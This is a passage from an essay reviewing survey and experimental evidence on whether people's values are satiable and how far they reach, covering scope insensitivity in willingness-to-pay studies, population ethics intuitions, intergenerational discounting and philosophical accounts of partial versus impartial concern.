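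The better reason to doubt the moral-satisfaction account is that the same oddities appear when people have no moral satisfaction to gain. Bishop points to experiments in which people paid real money for ordinary private goods and still valued an item differently depending on what it was bundled with. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results mostly went against three popular explanations: that people treat the question as a request for a contribution, that they feel good about taking part, and that they have a fixed budget for each sort of cause. Baron and Greene favoured an explanation based on prominence, roughly that the kind of good stands out in the question while its quantity does not.

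### How much sensitivity is enough

Carson argues mainly from a list of more than 30 surveys in which separate groups priced larger and smaller versions of a good, and those asked about the larger version were willing to pay significantly more. Nineteen of the surveys concerned things people value without using, such as distant beaches and spotted owls. He says the surveys that found no significant difference tended to have small samples, poor descriptions, or interviews by telephone or in shopping malls, where people are inattentive.

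He also points out that people discount promises they don't believe. In one survey, Kentuckians would pay less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because they thought the complete plan would never happen. Someone who cares about every bird might likewise offer no more to save many birds than to save a few, because they expect the larger plan to fail.

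Carson concedes that the bird study should probably count as evidence for the other side. David Schkade and John Payne, who study how people make decisions, repeated its questionnaire with about 30 people per group, who thought aloud as they answered. The average payments were $84, $62 and $122, but a few enormous answers had distorted them. Carson reanalyzed the data using the logarithm of each payment and found a significant increase with the number of birds. Yet by his equation, the typical payment only about doubles when the number of birds rises a hundredfold.

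Carson himself says that a scope test checks only the direction of the difference, not whether it is as large as it should be. His list therefore refutes the claim that people always ignore the numbers, but it doesn't support the claim that their concern rises in proportion to the numbers, which is the claim that matters for dividing values into two kinds.

Economists later argued about how much survey answers should change with scope. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the American government's ocean agency said that a survey could be judged unreliable for "inadequate responsiveness" to scope, but it didn't say how much responsiveness would be adequate. In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train proposed criteria, found that almost no past survey contained the data needed to apply them, and criticised a survey by David Chapman and others. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016)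 defended that survey in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. The right amount of sensitivity depends on the shape of people's values, which the survey was supposed to discover. If people will pay four times as much for six times the improvement, that is too little if their concern is linear and too much if it is nearly satiated.

An adding-up test avoids part of this difficulty. People price one area of wilderness, then a second on the assumption that the first is already safe, and then the two together. The first two prices should add up to the third whatever shape the value has, apart from small effects of having less money to spend. When the economist Peter Diamond and colleagues ran a similar test, people would pay little or nothing more for three areas than for one, but would pay as much for a second or third area, once the others were safe, as for the first. A satisfied value can't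 explain both answers, because if one area had been enough, the next should have been worth nothing. Carson objects that payments did rise with the size of the area in his reanalysis with Nicholas Flores, and that Diamond's further tests depend on the assumption that they did not.

Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, draws the most pessimistic conclusion, that many respondents have no settled preference about such things and make up an answer on the spot. This seems too strong for well-run surveys. Carson cites a comparison of 616 pairs of estimates, in which survey answers correlated at 0.83 or better with estimates from what people actually did. But those pairs concern goods such as recreation and clean air, for which behaviour can be observed. Answers about wildlife that the respondent will never see usually can't be checked against behaviour, so Hausman could be right about the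 cases that bear on far-reaching values.

### Feeling, calculation and seeing both numbers

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, explain flat answers by distinguishing valuing by feeling from valuing by calculation. People who rely on feeling respond to whether there is anything to value, so the change from none to some matters a great deal to them and further increases hardly matter. People who calculate respond more steadily to each increase. In one experiment, participants decided how much to give to rescue either one panda or four. The number made a clear difference when the pandas were shown as dots, but almost none when they were shown in photographs.

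The step nearly matches the capped shape, with the cap at about one panda. But how much a person thinks pandas matter, on reflection, shouldn't depend on whether a researcher draws them as dots. So at least one of the two answers is a poor guide to what the person values, though we can't tell which from this pattern.

*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* develops the idea that feelings are good for ranking things but bad for measuring them, which may explain the step. Someone who sees four pandas alongside one can feel that four are better, but not whether they are twice as good or four times. Someone who sees only the four has nothing to rank them against. The shoppers in Georgia were in that position, since few of them would have known whether 20,000 was a large or a small number of ducks.

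According to Carson, people who do see several quantities nearly always offer more money for larger ones. Kahneman argued that once people notice the survey is varying the number, they raise their price to look consistent, whatever the number is. That is plausible for simple cases, but it doesn't fit a study of Mono Lake in California, in which people priced three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, and the third, which would have knocked down many of the lake's famous limestone towers, much less than either. People merely trying to look consistent would have offered more each time.

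So people are more sensitive to numbers when they compare options side by side than when they see only one, and at least some of that sensitivity is real. They make most purchases this way, with the large jar next to the small one. But if they still rely on feeling when they compare, we should expect them to rank the options correctly but misjudge the proportions between them.

### Judging whole populations

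Studies of birds and wilderness are only distantly related to the claim that total wellbeing matters without limit. A few studies are more relevant because they cover whole populations. Respondents in these studies judge which outcome is better rather than say what they would pay, so their budgets don't affect the answers.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, so they counted lives that don't yet exist. They cared about both total and average wellbeing. If a population doubles and everyone is equally happy, the total doubles but the average stays the same. Valuing the average means counting everyone everywhere, but the average can never exceed the happiness of the best possible life, however many people there are.

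Concern for the average led participants to some strange judgements, such as preferring to add suffering people to a miserable world as long as the newcomers suffered less than those already there. Suppose a thousand people each have a wellbeing of −100, and another thousand arrive at −50. The average improves from −100 to −75, but the total worsens from −100,000 to −150,000, and nobody's life gets better. Participants' preference for the better total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

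Human extinction gives a sharper test, because the number of people at stake could be enormous. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or between the last two. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths. The second is the deaths of the remaining 1.6 billion people and the loss of all the descendants they would have had. If they would have had even 100 billion descendants, someone who counts every life equally should think the second loss is about sixteen times as bad as the first.

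Fewer than a quarter of participants in the basic version thought the second step was the greater one. This rose to about half when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences, and to around three-quarters when participants were told that humanity would otherwise go on to a wonderful future. The researchers conclude that people mostly think about the immediate deaths. That fits the population study, whose participants thought future happy lives were worth creating, at least when asked. People may value future lives but not think of them unless prompted.

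The prompts could have pushed people towards the answer that seemed expected, and even among those told about the long-term consequences, about half still thought the first step was greater. The utopian version changed the quality of the future as well as its salience, so it can't show that numbers alone changed anyone's answer.

### Which motive weakens as the need is met

The moral satisfaction that Kahneman and Knetsch described is close to what the economist James Andreoni calls warm glow, the satisfaction people get from their own giving apart from the good it does. If donors cared only about results, they should have given a dollar less for each extra dollar the government spent on a cause. Andreoni introduced warm glow to explain why the data did not show this.

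Bishop gives two thought experiments that separate concern for a cause from the warm glow of giving. Suppose Ann wants to give $50 to protect grizzly bears. In the first, something stops her from giving, but a stranger gives an extra $50 instead. If she is pleased about this, she cares about the bears. In the second, she gives her $50, but another donor cuts their gift by the same amount, so the bears are no safer. If she is still glad she gave, her gladness is warm glow. Most of us probably have both motives.

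Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, used real money to test whether people give because they care about the recipient or because they enjoy giving, a motive known as warm glow. Each participant could pay for books for one child whose home had suffered a fire, and a foundation also paid a fixed amount towards that child's books. If the foundation adds $6 and the participant starts with $6 less, a participant who cares only about the child would give exactly $6 less, because the child then receives the same total and the participant keeps the same amount. One who also enjoys giving would cut their gift by less than $6. Participants cut their gifts by almost the full amount when the foundation gave little, and by less when it gave a lot. The researchers concluded that concern for the child explained most of the giving and that warm glow was weak.

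The child's tenth book matters less than the first, so a donor's concern for the outcome fades as others meet the need. Warm glow doesn't fade in this way because it depends on the donor's own gift. For example, if the next dollar is worth 1.0 to the donor for the child's sake and 0.2 for the glow when the foundation gives little, warm glow supplies a sixth of the motive. If the value for the child's sake falls to 0.1 when the foundation gives a lot, and the glow is still worth 0.2, warm glow supplies two-thirds.

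In this experiment, concern for another person levelled off and selfish motives did not, which is the opposite of what some people would expect. But the concern levelled off because one child can use only so many books. The experiment gave each participant only one child, so it doesn't show whether they would have cared a thousand times as much about a thousand children who each had no books. Someone could think a tenth book is nearly worthless to any child and still give every child full weight.

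The case suggests a distinction within concern for others. A wish to relieve suffering may grow in step with the number of sufferers and still be fully satisfied once nobody suffers, just as the lifeguard's aim is met once every swimmer is saved. A wish for as much happiness as possible has no such end. Studies of giving to people in need concern the first wish, and a person could hold it without the second.

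### Mistake or preference

Yudkowsky thinks people make a mistake when they offer about the same amount however many birds would be saved. On the account he favours, a person who reads about the oil ponds pictures one exhausted, oil-soaked bird, and the strength of the feeling this causes determines how much they offer. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the number doesn't affect the amount. He urges people who want to do good effectively to reason from the number itself.

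A reader of the essay replied that people may be acting sensibly when they give the same amount to problems of very different sizes. Someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000. Faced with a huge problem, they might ask what each person should give if a fair number joined in, settle on $50, and give that whatever the problem's size. Desvousges's team found something similar while preparing their surveys, when many people in the focus groups were guessing what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team changed the wording to discourage this. The fair-share reply has some force, because a fair share of the cost is a poor measure of how much a person values the result. It explains less well why the amount stays the same as the number of birds grows. Saving a hundred times as many birds would surely need more netting, so a fair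 share of the cost should rise too.

A bolder defence is that flat answers show what people value. Perhaps they want somebody to do something about the ponds, or want to be the sort of person who helps, and the number of birds doesn't matter to them. This is consistent with economic theory, since, as Carson notes, the value people place on a good can stop rising once there is enough of it. If this is right, much concern for strangers is satiable at a low level, and the people who want ever more good done are a minority with unusual values.

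One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested testing these readings by giving people a fixed sum that must go to charity and asking how to spend it. Their own budgets then wouldn't limit them, and the size of the gift would stay the same. If they still didn't care whether it saved 2,000 birds or 200,000, this would be hard to explain by anything except inattention or real indifference to the number. Adding-up tests, which ask what people would pay to protect a second area of wilderness once the first is protected, also help. If the first area has satisfied the value, the second should be worth nothing to them, whereas people who had misjudged the value might still pay for it.

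The most direct evidence would be whether people stand by their answers once they see the inconsistency. An interviewer could ask the same person about 2,000 birds and, some weeks later, about 200,000. Suppose the answers are $80 and $88. The interviewer then points out that the person offered four cents a bird the first time and less than a twentieth of a cent the second. Someone who keeps both answers probably has a value that is nearly satisfied at 2,000 birds, while someone who wants to change an answer has made a mistake by their own standards. Because people like to please an interviewer, a second interviewer should argue for keeping the answers, to see whether that persuades just as many people.

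The population and extinction studies come nearest to this, and in both, prompting moved people towards the larger numbers. It is unclear whether such changes would last through longer reflection. On present evidence, the completely flat answers look more like mistakes than preferences, since they depend so much on pictures, wording and whether people see a second number. The evidence that most people's underlying concern is linear is much weaker, because hardly any of these studies found payments or judgements that rose in full proportion to the numbers, even among people who had the numbers in front of them.

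It would also matter which answer people changed. The person who offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 could restore the proportion by raising the second offer to $8,000, if they had the money, or by lowering the first to 88 cents. Either way, their concern would be linear in the number of birds. But if they lowered the first offer, each bird would matter to them about ninety times less than if they raised the second, and they might go on spending nearly all their money on restaurant dinners.

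## How far a value reaches, and whether near values are the limited ones

The surveys about oil ponds varied how many ducks the nets would save, but not where the ducks were. To measure reach, researchers keep the size of the benefit the same and vary who receives it, where, or when. Most people's concern weakens with distance but doesn't disappear, so reach is a matter of degree.

### Friends, compatriots and strangers

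In his 1992 theory of basic values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz separated two forms of care for others by their reach. He used "benevolence" for concern about the welfare of people one is often in contact with, such as family and friends, and "universalism" for concern about the welfare of all people and nature. In his questionnaires, people rate how important various aims are as guiding principles in their lives, and those who rate one of these two values highly tend to rate the other highly too. But rating one aim highly doesn't require giving up another, so someone can call both loyalty to friends and a world at peace supremely important without saying which they would sacrifice for the other.

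The economist Benjamin Enke and his colleagues have asked people to choose between those close to them and strangers. The largest of these studies, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden's *Universalism* (2025), surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll. Each person imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country, and the other was someone closer: a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or a person of the same religion or ethnic background. In a final question, the two people were a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

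On average, people gave about 63% to the person closer to them. Half of all decisions were equal splits, and 15% gave everything to the closer person. People favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries. The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but a person's country explained only about 8% of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation may be error in the answers.

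These splits imply how much weight a person gives each recipient. Suppose a person gives weight *a* to a friend's benefit and *b* to a stranger's, and each recipient's benefit rises with the logarithm of the money they receive. The best split then gives the friend a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a 63% share means that the friend counts about 1.7 times as much as the stranger. If the benefit of money levels off faster, say as −1/*x* for a gift of *x* dollars, the same split means that the friend counts about three times as much. An equal split means equal weights under either assumption.

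A weight of this sort measures how a person's concern is distributed, not how much of it there is. Ann might give a weight of 0.2 to both friends and strangers, while Ben gives 0.9 to friends and 0.5 to strangers. Ann would then split the money equally and Ben would give his friend 64% of it, even though Ben cares more about strangers than Ann does. The study also had only one person on each side. Someone who weights a friend 1.7 times as much as a stranger, and adds up strangers one by one, should prefer helping two strangers to helping the friend, and many people surely wouldn't. Their partiality may be stronger when the stakes are higher than hypothetical money, or their concern for strangers may not add up in this way, and we can't determine which from how they split money between two people.

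There is still reason to take the answers fairly seriously. In earlier American work by Enke and two co-authors, hypothetical splits correlated closely with splits of real money, and people who treated strangers more equally gave less to local community organisations and more to national or international ones. The worldwide data are messier, with people giving more to the distant person than to the close one in 11% of decisions. Those who did so by a wide margin were less likely to report having recently helped a stranger. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of them had mixed up the two recipients, and reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents. They report very similar results for most of their analyses without this correction.

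Many people evidently think they *ought* to put their own friends and family first. To test whether favouritism was instead a failure to live up to a belief in equal concern, the researchers asked half of the sample to do what they thought was morally right. The share given to the closer person fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Reasons that refer to their owner

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the standard account of how both kinds of concern could be justified. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he called a reason agent-neutral if one can state it in a general form without referring to the person who has it, and agent-relative if one can't. The fact that an act would reduce misery in the world is an agent-neutral reason to do it, because it applies to anyone who can act. The fact that an act would help *one's own* child is an agent-relative reason, because although every parent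 has a reason of this form, each parent's reason is to help their own child.

Nagel thought that some values give everyone a reason, while others give a reason only to the person who holds them. If someone is in severe pain, everyone has some reason to want it to stop. If someone badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, that person has a good reason to go, but this doesn't give the rest of us a reason to want them at the top. This supports the view that one person can hold two kinds of value without confusion. The distinction differs somewhat from the one between local and far-reaching values. A value can refer to its holder and still reach very far, as when a man wants his own descendants to rule the galaxy. A value can also be local without referring to its holder. A pilgrim who wants Jerusalem preserved may think that everyone has a reason to preserve it, even though the value concerns only one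 city.

The difference affects how many resources it takes to satisfy local values when many people hold them. If ten billion people each want five dinners a week with their own friends, someone has to provide fifty billion dinners a week, but if they all want the same temple to stand, one temple is enough. So the total needed grows with the population when values refer to their holder, even if each is easily satisfied, but not when they refer to a particular place.

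### People in the future

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, measured reach in time by asking members of more than 3,000 American households to choose between ways of controlling pollution. In one version, the government could afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A would save 100 lives now and programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. After each answer, the interviewer changed the terms to find out roughly where the person would switch.

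For the median respondent, one life saved today was worth 2.3 lives saved in five years, about six in 25 years and about 45 in a hundred years. 47% of respondents chose to save 100 lives today rather than 7,000 a century later, while about a tenth preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

These figures don't fit a single yearly discount. The five-year answer implies that a life loses about 17% of its weight with each year of delay. At that rate, one life today would be worth about twenty million lives in a hundred years, rather than 45. The hundred-year answer implies a discount of only 3.4% a year, but even at that rate, one life today would be worth more than 500 trillion lives in a thousand years. Few respondents would probably accept that, so their answers about a century are a poor guide to how they value the distant future.

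They may be a poor guide to the next century too. The researchers asked people who always chose the present why. In the Washington survey, which used delays of 25 to 100 years, 31% said that technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Both answers are reasons to doubt that programme B would save 200 people who would otherwise die, and neither implies that a future life matters less. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like a preference for the present.

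In 2003 the psychologist Shane Frederick showed that how much people favour the present generation over later ones depends on how the question is worded. He gave different versions to 401 people, and many of the versions revealed no preference for the present generation. Answers varied because some wordings bring considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others suppress them. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one version, in which participants chose between a programme that would save 300 lives in their own generation and one that would save 100 in their generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. About 80% chose the equal division.

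That could show a liking for equal shares more than a concern for the future, so Graham and colleagues tried taking the equal option away. In a survey of nearly 10,000 British adults, they offered three health policies:

| Policy | Own generation | Children's generation | Grandchildren's generation | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First version* | | | | |
| A | 3 million lives | 2 million | 1 million | 13% |
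| B | none | 3 million | 3 million | 26% |
| C | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 54% |
| *Second version* | | | | |
| A | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million | 23% |
| B | none | 3 million | 3 million | 22% |
| C | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million | 51% |

Without the equal option, about three-quarters of people still chose a policy that favoured later generations over their own. When the policies prevented floods instead of deaths, more people chose the one that did most for their own generation, but still only about three in ten. So the belief that ordinary people care little about anyone in the future looks wrong, or at least much too simple.

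However, this isn't evidence of impartial concern. Every policy in the table saves six million lives, so someone who counted each life equally, whenever it was lived, would have no preference between them. Only 8% of people in the first version and 5% in the second said they had none. The rest cared how the lives were distributed, and the wording gave them a reason to, because "your grandchildren's generation" is distant in time but close in kinship, and anyone with grandchildren will think of them. People who had never been parents were more likely than parents to choose the policy that favoured their own generation, even after the researchers controlled for age, health and education.

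In the American survey, by contrast, people with young children discounted lives 25 or more years ahead more heavily. Cropper and colleagues suggest that these parents wanted to protect their children while they were young. A single motive could explain both findings. A mother who cares most about her own daughter will favour the present if a question makes her picture her daughter at six, and the future if it makes her picture her daughter at sixty. Concern that extends far into the future may therefore still be limited to one family.

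### Four combinations

A value can therefore be local in one respect and extensive in another, so it is worth checking each combination of reach and shape. The claim that human values come in two kinds predicts many examples in two corners of this table and few in the others:

| | A modest amount is enough | No amount is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | A dinner with friends | The wealth of one's own dynasty |
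| **Far-reaching** | That humanity survives; that each species persists | Total welfare |

Dinner with friends and total welfare fit the expected pattern, in which near values are limited and far-reaching ones are not. A few dinners a week are enough, and they have to be with these particular friends, so parties in another galaxy don't satisfy the want. Total welfare counts every happy life wherever it occurs, and each one adds as much as the last.

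Dynastic ambition is a hard case for the idea that near values are limited. A man may want his family to be as rich as possible, for generation after generation, and not care about anyone else's. His concern is for a few people, but those people could own anything, including distant galaxies. Part of this is a wish for rank, but he may want the fortune to grow even if there is nobody left to outdo. Similar wishes were common enough that, from the seventeenth century, English judges developed a rule against perpetuities to limit how long a dead owner could control an estate. The rule is evidence that some landowners wanted their families to keep property for a very long time, though not that they wanted unlimited amounts of it.

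Over enough generations, concern for one's descendants also stops being local. If each descendant has two children with someone outside the family, there are about 8.6 billion descendants after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, more than the number of people now alive. The true number would be lower because family trees overlap long before then. But a man who wanted every descendant to prosper would still eventually have to want something close to the prosperity of mankind. To keep his value local, he would have to restrict it, for example to eldest sons or to those who carry the family name.

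The wish for humanity to survive covers people anywhere, for as long as there might be people, but a second galaxy full of them wouldn't make it any truer that humanity has survived. Someone with this wish might still want more than one settlement as insurance. If each settlement has a 10% chance of dying out in some period, and the chances are independent, a second one raises the probability that somebody survives from 90% to 99%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. The gains shrink quickly, so even a very cautious person needs only a small part of the universe to satisfy this wish. The wish that each species persist is similar, with a separate limit for each species.

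Such wishes don't seem rare. Participants in earlier studies who cared about average wellbeing, or about the share of a refugee camp that aid would save, were concerned with distant strangers, but their concern had an upper limit. The scope tests found hardly anyone whose concern for distant people or animals rose in proportion to their number. These findings suggest that we shouldn't assume a value is unlimited just because it is far-reaching.

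The inference from "local" to "limited" is somewhat stronger. One reason is that a value that concerns a place is limited by what the place can hold. A woman might welcome every additional oak in her valley, but the valley has room for only so many. That limit can still be high compared with other uses of the same land. The argument also doesn't extend to values that concern a person or a family, whose possessions can be anywhere, so it doesn't apply to the dynasty.

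If many far-reaching values turn out to be satiable, it becomes easier to satisfy everyone, because the people who hold them will want less than we thought. Insatiable local values would make it harder if they turn out to be common, because their holders will compete for the distant resources that were supposed to be left for people who care about total welfare. So this division of resources could still work even if reach and satiability are only weakly correlated, provided that people like the dynast are few or have little power.

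### Things that nothing can replace

Another reason to expect local values to be limited doesn't depend on space running out. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. He distinguished valuing a particular thing from valuing the value it contains. Someone who cares only about the value will destroy a good painting to make a slightly better one, while someone who cares about the painting itself has a reason to refuse, even though the world would then contain a little less beauty.

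Cohen also described a more personal attachment, to an eraser he had used since he first became a lecturer. He would have hated to lose it even if he could have had another just as worn and dingy. Having *that* eraser fully satisfied his value, and a thousand more like it would have added nothing. Attachment to a particular thing makes a value both local and satiable, because there is only one such thing and it is in one place. Many of the mundane wants are like this. A parent wants these particular children to turn out well and wouldn't regard a larger number of equally promising children as an improvement.

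This is probably the best explanation of why the two properties so often occur together. It also shows how one might occur without the other, because people can care about particular things without being near them. Cohen's bias applies to whatever has value in its own right, so a person who shares it may want every existing cathedral, forest and language to last, including those they will never encounter. That concern extends to valuable things everywhere, but only to those that already exist. Their number, which may be enormous, limits the concern, and making new cathedrals doesn't satisfy it.

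A critic might call this a preference for the status quo. If history had gone differently, Cohen would be defending other paintings, so protecting these ones can seem arbitrary. Cohen can accept this, because he was defending a bias and didn't claim that it should always win. A large enough gain in value may require giving up the old thing. The same objection would also count against loving one's own children, who are the children one happened to have. It is a stronger objection to a rule for governing everybody than to one person's attachments.

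A simple value function, which converts an amount into a score, does not fully capture Cohen's bias. Suppose there are two statues worth 10 each, and destroying them would allow a third worth 21 to be made. A function of the total scores the new statue higher, by 21 to 20. To represent Cohen's view, the function has to take account of which statues already exist and add something for keeping them. This is easy to do, but asking someone how many statues they want will not reveal the extra value they place on keeping existing ones.

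### The exchange about Nardo's claim

Several readers of Nardo's essay challenged the idea that people's values can be sorted into groups that want different resources. One asked about a person who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who would find a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. If the first person gets their way on Earth, the second can't, and dividing up the galaxies doesn't resolve their conflict.

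Nardo replied that people who take this view of nature, such as the writer Brian Tomasik, tend to care about suffering in proportion to its amount, no matter when it occurs. They should therefore care much more about the rest of the universe than about one planet, and could accept wild animals on Earth in exchange for enough influence elsewhere. He admitted that he had no good answer for someone who cared only about ending all suffering on Earth, but he thought such people were rare. The reader answered that there are both people like Tomasik and people who think nature has value in itself, so somebody loses in any future.

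Both have a point, but they measure different things. If wild nature remained on Earth, Tomasik, as Nardo describes him, would lose only a tiny fraction of what he cares about, while the imagined person who cares only about suffering on Earth would lose everything. Nardo calls this person's values exotic, but by his own criteria they are at least partly mundane, since they concern one planet and a single achievable result would fully satisfy them.

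In his reply he also offered a harder example of his own. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Each side wants a particular building on that site, and a distant galaxy would satisfy neither. The essay had used sacred sites to support the division, because a believer who cares about Mecca or the Ganges won't accept a simulation or an equivalent place elsewhere. The same attachment to a particular place makes the conflict over the Temple Mount so difficult, since neither side can be compensated with more of something else.

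The competing claims to the Temple Mount and the wish for suffering on Earth to end both fit the pattern that near values are limited. But they show that people with limited, local values can still be hard to satisfy. Two modest wants can conflict completely if they concern the same place, and making everyone richer doesn't resolve the conflict. Counting the people who have mixed values, like the dynast's, would not reveal these conflicts.

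Nardo's essay ranks futures by their distance from ordinary human life, ranging from cars and weekend parties to arrangements of matter that may contain no beings whose welfare counts. Another reader thought this was the wrong axis, and argued that the important distinction is between provincial and long-term concerns. A person could want to be "a crazy cyborg" and still care deeply about living near the historical Earth, while someone with ordinary human tastes might want vast numbers of happy, recognisable people in distant clusters of galaxies.

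This is an improvement because it separates what a value is about from how far it extends, and how far it extends determines which resources its holder will compete for. But the proposed axis combines reach in space with reach in time, and a provincial value can be long-term. Nardo shows this when he explains why he would rather divide the universe by region than by era. If ordinary human values had the first million years and the exotic ones took over afterwards, every sacred site would eventually be handed over, and so would the descendants of the people then living. This conflicts with his mundane values, which concern a small region but extend indefinitely in time. Place, time and amount therefore need separate measurements.

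### What a survey would have to ask

None of the studies so far tests whether the exceptions are as rare as Nardo thinks. Cappelen and colleagues varied the distance between giver and recipient but always had one recipient on each side. The bird surveys varied the number of birds but kept the distance fixed. A survey would have to vary both distance and number for the same people to show how common the mixed cases are.

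An interview could begin by asking a woman to compare helping relatives with helping strangers. Suppose she thinks that sparing one cousin a year of illness is as good as sparing ten strangers. The interviewer then asks how many strangers would match ten cousins. If her concern is linear in both, she should say a hundred. If she says a thousand, her concern for strangers levels off faster than her concern for cousins. If she says no number would be enough, her concern for strangers may have a ceiling.

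She may instead think she has a duty to her cousins that numbers can't override. That would be an agent-relative reason of the sort Nagel described, and we could infer little from it about how much she values the strangers' health. To find out which she means, the interviewer could leave out her family and ask whether she would rather someone else spared a thousand strangers or a million, and what she would give up to make it the million.

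Another weakness of trades between cousins and strangers is that they only compare the two values with each other. If a respondent's concern for both levelled off at the same rate, she would give the same answers as someone whose concern never levelled off. The survey therefore needs a separate measure, such as gambles. The interviewer could ask whether she would rather save a thousand strangers for certain or take an even chance of saving three thousand. Someone who values every life equally and cares only about the expected total should take the gamble. Many people would refuse it simply because they dislike risk, so the interviewer would also have to ask about gambles on cousins and compare the answers.

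Questions about time need the same care, because a survey that compares "your grandchildren's generation" with your own changes both the date and the family connection. A better survey would ask about four people: a relative now, a stranger now, a descendant in two hundred years and a stranger in two hundred years. The interviewer should also say that the help is certain to work and ask for reasons, since many of the people questioned by Cropper and colleagues were thinking about technology and uncertainty. Real stakes would also help. In *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024) designed a survey in which respondents decide how many meals for homeless people and how much clean water a donation will pay for now or in twenty years.

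To identify dynasts, the survey would have to ask what people would give up to raise their family's fortune from, say, $1 billion to $10 billion if the family could never give any of it away. Without that condition, someone who wanted the money to fund hospitals would look like a dynast.

Suppose a survey did all this for one local and one far-reaching value in each of fifty people, and sorted the hundred values as follows:

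| | Satiable | Insatiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | 40 | 10 |
| **Far-reaching** | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between reach and shape would be 0.6, which is high for psychology, and Nardo could fairly say that the properties cluster. But one local value in five would still have no limit, and that might be enough to start a contest for the distant galaxies. If only one in a hundred had no limit, the danger would be smaller but much harder to measure. A sample of a thousand people would include about ten real cases, and if 7% of respondents misread a question, as seems to have happened in the worldwide study, there would be about 70 mistaken answers.

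The survey would also have to account for how much each person owns. A wish held by one person in a thousand matters far more if that person owns a large part of the economy than if they have an average income, and random samples contain very few people that rich. In the worldwide study, people with higher incomes gave slightly less to strangers, in rich and poor countries alike. The difference is small and concerns hypothetical gifts, so it can't show that the rich have dynastic ambitions. But it doesn't support the hope that people's concern spreads outward once they have enough for themselves.

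## Dividing resources between the two kinds within one person

Suppose a woman wants five dinners a week with her friends and also wants as little suffering in the world as possible. The money she spends on dinners can't also go to helping strangers, so she needs some way to decide between the two. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can provide one.

### Accounts of the divided person

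In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1907) held that reason cannot settle the hardest conflicts between a person's own happiness and everyone's. He found it as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that he ought to promote the happiness of everyone. He also thought it reasonable for a person to seek their own greatest happiness, and he had no comparable certainty that the two aims always recommend the same act. They would if a God rewarded duty, but Sidgwick could not establish that such a God exists by reflecting on morality alone. Reason still directs us firmly in ordinary cases, where duty and self-interest agree, but in a real conflict practical reason is "divided against itself" and stops moving us either way, so the stronger of two groups of non-rational impulses decides. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek recalls in *Dualizm rozumu praktycznego* that the first edition ended more gloomily,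 saying that the "Cosmos of Duty" collapses into chaos without a reconciliation.

*The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) separates a practical problem from a problem about knowledge. The practical problem is that a person can't work out what they ought to do when the two principles conflict. The problem about knowledge is that Sidgwick took both principles to be self-evident, which they can't be if they contradict each other. Growing richer could ease the practical problem by making conflicts rarer, but a single imaginable conflict is enough to cast doubt on the principles. Even the practical relief would be limited for Sidgwick's egoist. Unlike the person of modest wants whom Nardo has in mind, he wants as much happiness for himself as he can get, so his private aim is never complete.

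Thomas Nagel gave the conflict a political form in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). He thought that each of us occupies two standpoints and can't give up either. From the personal standpoint, our own projects and family matter most to us, while from the impersonal one we see that everyone's life matters equally and that ours is one among billions. He hoped that institutions could do much to reconcile the two, since citizens who pay taxes for fair public services can then get on with their own lives in good conscience. He was less hopeful about a world divided between very rich and very poor people, because the poor could reasonably refuse to settle for a little help and the rich could reasonably refuse to give up most of what they have. This difficulty depends on how much the rich would have to give up. If one per cent of their wealth could end poverty, it would be hard to call their refusal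 reasonable.

In *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality*, the social scientist Howard Margolis proposed a rule describing how people divide their resources. He imagined a man called Smith who contains a selfish self and a group-oriented self. The blog post *69. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (Crawl Across the Ocean, 2010) quotes the rule. Smith gives more weight to himself as the share of his resources he has already spent on others grows. He is also more inclined to give the next pound away if it would do the group much more good than it would do him. He reaches a balance when the next pound, after weighting, is worth the same to him either way. Margolis thought evolution could sustain this altruism more easily than an unlimited kind, because selfish people can't exploit it as badly.

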